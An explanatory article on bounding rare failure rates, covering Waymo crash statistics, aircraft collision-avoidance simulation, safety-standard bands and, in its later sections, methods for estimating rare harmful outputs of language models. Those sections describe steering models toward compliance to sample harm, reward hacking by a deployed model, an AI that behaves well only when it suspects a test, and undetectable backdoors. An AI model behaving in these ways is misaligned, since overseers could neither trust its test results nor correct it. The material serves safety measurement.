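The evidence gets weaker when we split the data by city or type of crash. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which it lists as a 100% reduction. At the human rate, drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, the chance of none is below 1 in 10,000. The reduction in airbag crashes at intersections is clear (12 against 241), but the one in head-on crashes is not (9 against 13).

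Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. In the first, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A second covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, using federal reports on automated vehicles and state databases of police-reported crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall figure rests on 64 driverless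 crashes, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two limits of this study. The cars did not use freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and they often drove empty, so there were fewer people to injure. On the second point, Waymo replies that its own figures count injuries to anyone in the crash. Airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car, fell by about as much as injuries.

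Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo's cars with average human drivers, who include distracted people in old cars. They suspect that the figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Older cars therefore explain little of the difference, though the study did not separate out distracted or drunk drivers.

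All these figures describe whole vehicles, so they can't show how often any one neural network fails. A crash rate also reflects the sensors, the rest of the software and the remote staff who advise the car in unusual situations.

### Which software drove the miles

A sampling bound applies to one fixed version of a component, but Waymo's 271 million miles cover many software releases. The total gives an average over those releases, weighted by how far each one drove. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* takes the strict view that any change restarts the count, unless the developers can justify keeping the old data. By that standard, the software now on the road does not have a 271-million-mile record.

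Waymo combines the miles from different releases because separating them by release would weaken the statistics. For example, a release might stay on the road for four weeks and cover 16 million miles. Human drivers would have about 3.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance. If the release has none, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. A release with ten times Waymo's average rate of serious-injury crashes would have a 17% chance of having none in those four weeks.

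Engineers can detect a deterioration sooner by counting minor crashes than by counting deaths. At its average rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes in 16 million miles, so a release that tripled the rate would have about 32, too many to attribute to chance. But to draw a conclusion about deaths, the engineers would have to assume that fatal crashes rise along with minor ones.

Developers therefore need other evidence before a release. Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and later uses the crash record to check its method. Developers also commonly deploy a new type of vehicle on a small scale and expand if nothing unexpected happens, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes. This limits the harm a bad version can do, but the first stage covers too few miles to provide much evidence about rare crashes.

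A large fleet can also repeat the same conditions. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives the example of a program that can't handle leap days. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies would have accumulated 35 million failure-free hours by then, and all would fail on the same day. Similarly, Waymo's five areas get little snow, so its mileage is almost no evidence about driving in snow.

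### Simulating encounters between aircraft

A collision-avoidance system matters only when two aircraft come close to each other, which is rare. Engineers therefore simulate encounters instead of whole flights:

1. They build an encounter model from recordings of real traffic. This is a probability distribution over the ways in which two aircraft can approach each other, including their speeds, headings and changes of altitude.
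2. They draw a random encounter from the model and simulate it without the system.
3. They simulate the same encounter with the system, including sensor errors and the pilot's response.
4. They repeat this for many encounters and divide the number of near collisions with the system by the number without it.

The result is called the risk ratio. A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine-tenths of the risk, after counting any near collisions its own advice causes.

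If 1% of encounters ended in a near collision without ACAS Xu and 0.1% with it, the 1.5 million simulated encounters would produce about 15,000 near collisions without the system and 1,500 with it. That is enough to measure the risk ratio with a standard error of about 3%.

The method can also produce very low hourly failure rates. If an aircraft has one such encounter every 10,000 flight hours, failing in 0.1% of encounters means one near collision every 10 million hours. At that encounter rate, the 1.5 million simulations represent 15 billion flight hours, far more than the test durations that Butler and Finelli considered feasible.

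But the simulations can't measure how often encounters happen or show whether the model includes every kind. If the model leaves out 1 in 1,000 real encounters and the system fails on all of them, the real rate of near collisions is twice the estimate. The ACAS Xu proofs can cover unusual encounters within their stated regions, however unlikely those encounters are in the model, but they apply only to the network's advice.

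### Bands for safety functions

The general safety standard IEC 61508 groups requirements into bands. The table gives the number of failure-free tests needed for each band at 95% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the less strict end of each band, which gives the smaller number in each range. The standard's own table uses the stricter end, which gives the larger number.

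| Failures per demand | Demands needed | Failures per hour | Hours needed | Can real-time testing supply the hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30–300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000–3 million | Yes: 4 months to 3.4 years with 100 units |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300–3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3–30 million | Only the less strict end with 100 units |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000–30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30–300 million | Only with thousands of units |
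| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000–300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million–3 billion | No: at least 340 years with 100 units |

For functions that act on demand, testing can demonstrate failure rates in all four bands if engineers can reproduce a realistic demand quickly. For functions that work continuously, it can demonstrate only the first one or two bands unless a large fleet is already in service or a simulator runs much faster than real time.

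The numbers also hold only if the tests match real use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developers had assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing with a normal GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence, however long it continued.

### What sets the cost of a test

When software can run the component and check its output, each test takes very little time, though checking can take longer than running. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a control algorithm already in service that ran about a million times a second on one processor core. Using a program to check each answer against a formal specification reduced the speed to 320 tests a second. At that speed, one core could still run 3 million tests in 2.6 hours,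 enough to support a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence.

At that speed, testing every input can sometimes replace proof. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core computer could try them all in under four hours. If the output depends only on the current input and the checker is correct, passing every test is as conclusive as a proof.

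Faster computers can't shorten physical tests. At 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles take 11 million hours of driving. A commercial service can recover much of the expense from fares, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk of any failures during the test.

Human judgement is also slow. If a person needs ten seconds to label a photograph, 3,000 labels take about a day's work and 3 million take over four years. Researchers in the IIHS study likewise read crash descriptions by hand and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, warned that this is unsustainable as fleets grow.

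People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Waymo must report any physical contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, and Infobae gives a total of 797 reported crashes in six months. But in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Human drivers don't report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. The rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing the number of crashed Waymo cars per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make them look about 1.8 times worse than they are.

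### Doubt about the simulator and the judge

As computation gets cheaper, the simulator becomes the main source of doubt. Let s be the share of cases in which the real system fails but the simulated one passes. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + s.

A billion simulations without a failure bring the first term down to 3 × 10⁻⁹. But engineers can bound s only by comparing simulations with real runs, and 3,000 real runs without such a disagreement show only that s is at most 1 in 1,000. The combined bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000. Another 3,000 real runs with no disagreement would halve it, but even a billion more simulations would hardly change it.

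Errors by the judge, whether a person or a program, have a similar effect. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the true failure rate is twice the measured one, which may be tolerable. But if it misses every failure of one kind, the test gives no bound on how often that kind occurs. False alarms are also a problem, because a judge that wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 tests raises 300 false alarms in 3 million tests, and someone has to investigate each one.

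Waymo also studies deaths in simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with the automated car. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful because there aren't yet enough real miles to settle the question. But the test includes only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal a fatal mistake that no human driver would make.

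### Requirements and evidence compared

The table lists the required failure rates alongside the evidence. For driving, the required rate is that of human drivers, though a regulator could demand a lower one. For the small control algorithm, it is the rate Ashmore uses as an example.

| Use | Required rate | Failure-free tests at 95% | Cost of one test | Testing achieved | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
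| Driving, any injury | 3.77 crashes per million miles | 0.8 million miles | A mile of driving | 271 million miles, 82% fewer crashes | None for the whole vehicle |
| Driving, serious injury or death | 0.21 crashes per million miles | 14 million miles | A mile of driving, plus a police report for each serious crash | 271 million miles, 95% fewer crashes | None for the whole vehicle |
| Driving, deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | A mile of driving | 271 million miles, no clear result | None for the whole vehicle |
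| Aircraft collision avoidance | A low risk ratio | Does not apply, because some failures are expected | A short simulation | 1.5 million encounters for ACAS Xu | For the network's advice in stated regions |
| Small control algorithm | 1 failure per million inputs | 3 million inputs | 3 milliseconds, mostly for checking | All 134 million inputs feasible in under 4 hours | A complete test would serve as one |
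| Flight control | 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour | 3 billion hours | An hour of operation | Out of reach in real time | Only for properties of small components |

The result for driving deaths could change next. If Waymo keeps driving 4 million miles a week, it will pass 578 million miles around the end of 2027. If it has reduced deaths as much as injuries, it would then have a good chance of a statistically clear result. That result would apply to the average of all its software versions, not to the version on the road at the time.

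## Rare failures of language models, where neither proof nor plain sampling reaches

Waymo's fleet takes more than a year to drive 275 million miles. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 2 billion ChatGPT prompts a day, so ChatGPT receives 275 million prompts in a little over three hours. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million means about 2,000 harmful answers a day.

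If a single failure would be catastrophic, the permitted rate is far lower. To keep the expected number of failures in a year to 0.1, the failure probability per prompt must be below 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about 2.2 × 10¹³ tests without a failure. That is thirty years of ChatGPT's traffic, and a person or program would have to judge every answer.

Proof can't currently rule out the rare failures that sampling misses. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and the queries covered only changes to single photographs. The competition's transformers, the type of network behind language models, had at most 76,000 parameters, whereas the smallest model that Angell and colleagues tested has about a billion. That model also runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer, and each token becomes part of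 the next input.

The property is also hard to state, because nobody has a formula for "harmful". Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a second model could define such a property through yes-or-no answers about each output. But a verifier would then have to handle both models, and the proof would establish only that the second model never labels an output harmful.

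Even a perfect verifier would usually return a counterexample. A language model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities that the network calculates, and the standard formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero. Every text therefore has some chance of appearing, including every harmful one. (Some settings avoid this by excluding improbable tokens or always taking the most probable one.) "Never" is then false from the start, and we can only ask how often:

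p = Σ D(x) · h(x),

where D(x) is the probability of prompt x in use and h(x) is the chance that the answer to it is harmful. For the deterministic networks in earlier sections, h(x) was always 0 or 1.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests try many prompts but sample only one answer to each, which gives very little information about h(x). Angell and colleagues instead had five models answer each of 313 plainly harmful requests 10,000 times. The requests came from a standard collection and contained no tricks to get around the models' training. A judge model scored every answer. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

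| Model | Single answer, most probable token each time | At least one of 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If h(x), the probability of a harmful answer on each attempt, is 1 in 1,000, about 700 attempts give an even chance of getting one.

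The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. But even if all the flagged requests for Olmo-3-7B were false alarms, the judge's false-alarm rate on that model's answers would be only about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms would explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, though the judge may err more often on one model's style than on another's.

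Running every request 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with a deliberately corrupted copy of the model as the source of samples:

1. Record the model's internal activations on sets of safe and unsafe examples. The difference between the two averages is a "steering vector".
2. Add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, which makes it much more willing to comply.
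3. Keep the corrupted copy close to the original, by letting it write only the first few tokens or by mixing its probabilities with the original's.
4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Suppose the original model starts to comply with a request once in 10,000 attempts, the copy does so half the time, and both then write the same harmful text. Each harmful answer from the copy has a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy are harmful, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

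In the experiments, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same rates as 10,000 plain ones for most requests. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two milder faults, flattery and invented facts, which the researchers measured using 20 leading questions for each. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

This comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples found nothing, so it tests the method only down to rates of roughly 10⁻⁴. It doesn't check the paper's much smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹². If the original model can produce harm in a way that the steering vector does not encourage, the samples may miss it, which would make the estimate too low. Any importance sampling that covers only one failure region has this problem. The method also needs the model's weights, so outside testers can't use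 it if the developer keeps them private.

The estimated rate depended heavily on how a request was worded. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 innocent paraphrases of each request. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate was 0.02% for the original wording and 45% for the worst paraphrase. A low h(x) for one prompt is therefore poor evidence about another prompt, and a claim about p needs some way to account for untested prompts.

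### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompts will be in a deployment much larger than the test. They call h(x) the elicitation probability and look at how its highest values grow with the number of prompts. Let T(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Their law is

−ln T(n) = A · n⁻ᵇ,

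where A and b are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 produces harm with a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 with a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the law, it shrinks by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer, to 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The worst of a million prompts should therefore produce harm about 6.5% of the time, although no prompt in the test did so more than about once in 10,000 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the 10⁻⁴ measurement had been a third as large, the forecast would be about 1.4%.

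Jones and colleagues tested the law on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They fitted it to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test results. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk.

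These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because one run of the model is enough to calculate it. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error there was only a factor of 1.5.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates of h(x), and the forecasts were accurate for unseen prompts. However, they apparently split the paraphrases at random between the test and deployment sets. With 25 paraphrases of each request and 30% of them in the test set, nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets, so the result is weaker evidence about requests on a new subject.

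Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting also assumes the tested prompts and the prompts in use come from the same source. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests, whereas a day of ChatGPT traffic is two million times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts. The ten highest values in a small test also can't reveal an isolated prompt that behaves like the three-ReLU spike.

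### Where the prompts come from

Statistical certificates avoid extrapolation. The engineer states a distribution over prompts, samples from it, and bounds the chance that the next sample gives a bad answer. Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published certificates for bias in 2025, and for catastrophic answers in longer conversations in 2026. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) say that this work gives probabilistic guarantees over stated distributions but is too coarse for rare behaviour. As with any other sampling bound, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a bad answer is below one in a million takes 3 million conversations without one.

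OpenAI has a better source of prompts than most testers because it can use real ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut these conversations off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to predict their rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

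The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (getting a good score in training without doing the task properly). The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools the model could use, and much less to changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it did better in the categories that changed substantially.

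For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003%. At 2 billion prompts a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 60,000 times a day.

Eshra and colleagues look for rarer behaviour with a version of multi-level splitting that needs no access to the model's internals. Their tool, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a small surrogate model. It scores each prompt by the length of the answer, then makes small changes to the numbers behind the highest-scoring prompts. An answer that runs to 20,000 tokens counts as a failure, because it wastes a great deal of computing. GPT-5.4 failed on an estimated 1.3% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning effort set to high, on about 0.03%. The second estimate took 3,700 prompts; plain sampling would have found about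 one failure in that many.

These rates apply only to the artificial prompts. One Nvidia model failed on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and on 0.9% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the rates as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in use. They also do not claim that their method is accurate for rates much lower than those they could check by plain sampling.

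### Estimating a catastrophe that nobody has found

All of these methods need some trace of the failure in the samples, whether from a corrupted copy of the model, from answers that are nearly long enough to count, or from a small but measurable elicitation probability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a research group that works on the theory of making AI systems behave as intended. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes to do without such a trace.

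ARC's example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. A neural network detector flags such actions. Developers now usually look for inputs that trigger the detector and train the assistant on them. ARC worries that the remaining dangerous inputs may be so rare that no search finds them. They could still matter if the system handles far more inputs in use than in testing, or if a change in conditions makes the rare inputs common.

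The hardest case is a system that behaves well whenever it classifies an input as a possible test. ARC argues that such a system would occasionally misclassify a test as real use. Its probability of catastrophe on test inputs would then be tiny, but still much higher than that of a well-intentioned system, which has no reason to take such elaborate harmful actions. An estimate of this probability could be wrong by a large factor and still distinguish the two systems.

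An engineer can estimate the probability of failure without finding a failing input by calculating how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network. In the simplest version, the engineer describes the inputs by their means and covariances, uses these and the weights to calculate the means and covariances of the next layer, treats that layer's values as normally distributed, and repeats the process through to the output.

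A single neuron shows the appeal and the risk of estimating failure probabilities with a bell curve. Suppose it adds 12 independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a failure occurs when the sum exceeds 11. The sum has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, without any sampling or a known failing input. The exact answer is 1/12!, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the estimate is about 140 times too high.

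The estimate can also be too low. ARC imagines a detector that reacts only when an action is extreme in 20 respects at once. Suppose the network has a feature for each respect, and each feature is active 1% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, but this assumes the features are independent. If a single cause activates all 20 together, the true probability could be as high as 1%.

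### Sampling against extrapolation

Wu and Hilton tested the idea on transformer language models with one, two and four layers, which always chose the most probable next token. The task was to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular token. The models were small enough for the true frequencies to be known. The tests used eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and unconnected English words.

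To find the true rates, the researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs of each kind, about 4.3 billion. They then picked 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ runs, about 65,500, so that plain sampling would almost always find nothing. There were four methods:

- One form of importance sampling makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately, using gradients to identify them.
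- Another changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the target, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the network's last internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them.
- The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

The last two are forms of "activation extrapolation", which works without an input that produces the target. To illustrate the recombination step, suppose the model produces the target only when both parts of its activations are in the top 1 in 10,000 of their ranges. In 65,500 runs, each part gets there six or seven times, but almost certainly never both in the same run. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of which produce the target, for an estimate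 of 10⁻⁸. This estimate is right if the parts are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Importance sampling did best, with both versions averaging a lower loss than Quadratic Logit Decomposition at every model size. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The version of importance sampling that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk on the larger ones. The margins varied a lot between kinds of input.

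The experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of the other tokens, which nobody would have for real catastrophes. Every target token had also appeared in the 4.3 billion runs, so a failing input always existed and a search could often have found one. ARC is mainly interested in cases where searching is hopeless, and this test included few if any of those. For the rarest targets, even the "true" rate was estimated from about four appearances and could easily be wrong by half.

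The Alignment Research Center's commentary on the experiment, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives an example where importance sampling must fail. The example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but anyone who knows what the function does can estimate the probability of that output at 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, by treating the bits as random.

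ARC has since worked on simpler networks, and its results do not cover language models. It reports a method for estimating the probability that a random point satisfies many random linear conditions at once, which is the chance that every ReLU in a random layer is inactive. According to ARC, the method competes with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC also believes it can handle networks with several layers of random weights and normally distributed inputs, but it has not finished the proof. It has partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

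### An estimate without a guarantee

A proof can establish with certainty that the failure probability p is zero, and a sampling bound has a stated probability δ of being wrong. An estimate of p from the network's internals comes with neither certainty nor a δ. It is the best figure given the structure found so far, and discovering that two features share a cause could raise it a billionfold. An engineer therefore can't use it to claim that p is below 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence.

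Developers could still use the estimate to compare two versions of a model, or to flag a model for closer study if the figure is suspiciously high. They could also train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the failures it finds, which developers already do. ARC values activation extrapolation partly because it could reduce the probability of failures that no search has found. But training against an estimate could also teach the model to exploit the estimate's errors, which would lower the estimate without reducing the risk.

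### Objections and replies

The simplest objection to the approach is that it has not beaten importance sampling. ARC admitted this in 2024, and Wu and Hilton's results are consistent with it. ARC replies that importance sampling can improve only up to a point, because it has to find failures, while methods that use the network's structure are still at an early stage. The SHA-256 example supports ARC's claim about importance sampling. It gives much weaker support to the claim about structural methods, because people designed SHA-256 and know what it does, whereas nobody has a comparable description of a large language model.

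Building the detector is another difficulty. ARC says it does not yet know how to make one that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but almost never flags a useful model. It hopes a detector with many gaps would be enough. In another of its examples, an AI system guards a diamond, and a skilled thief deceives the sensors nearly every time. If the thief is caught once in a trillion attempts, a sufficiently sensitive estimate would still reveal the danger. Such an estimate doesn't help with a kind of harm that the detector never recognises.

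The experiment's inputs were also unlike real prompts, because each token was independent of the others. Its "failures" were single tokens that a simple filter could block. Wu and Hilton accept both points. They suggest drawing inputs from a text generator and having a second model judge whether a whole answer counts as a failure.

More realistic inputs would still leave a gap between the stated distribution and real use. Wu and Hilton propose a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. For prompts of 100 tokens from their models' vocabulary of 48,262, a uniform distribution gives each prompt a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸. If an attacker needs one particular prompt to get a harmful output, the estimate would have to be precise enough to separate 10⁻⁴⁶⁸ from zero, and a harmless model might produce the same output by accident far more often. To address this,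 they propose defining a catastrophe so strictly that no model could cause one by accident. ARC would also let a red team, a group that plays the attacker, choose the distribution, so that dangerous inputs become less rare. The estimate would then cover only attacks that the red team's process could conceivably produce.

ARC's recent theoretical results don't close this gap, because they fix the distribution of inputs in advance. Structured inputs can be represented as random noise by attaching a program to the model that turns noise into realistic text, then treating the two as one network. But that program generates only the kinds of text its designers planned for. ARC concedes that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on inputs chosen by an adversary.

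Cryptography sets a further limit because, under the assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, no efficient tester can detect certain planted backdoors, even with access to all the weights. An efficient estimate that was reliably higher for networks with such a backdoor would reveal it, so no such estimate can exist under those assumptions, however well someone models the activations.
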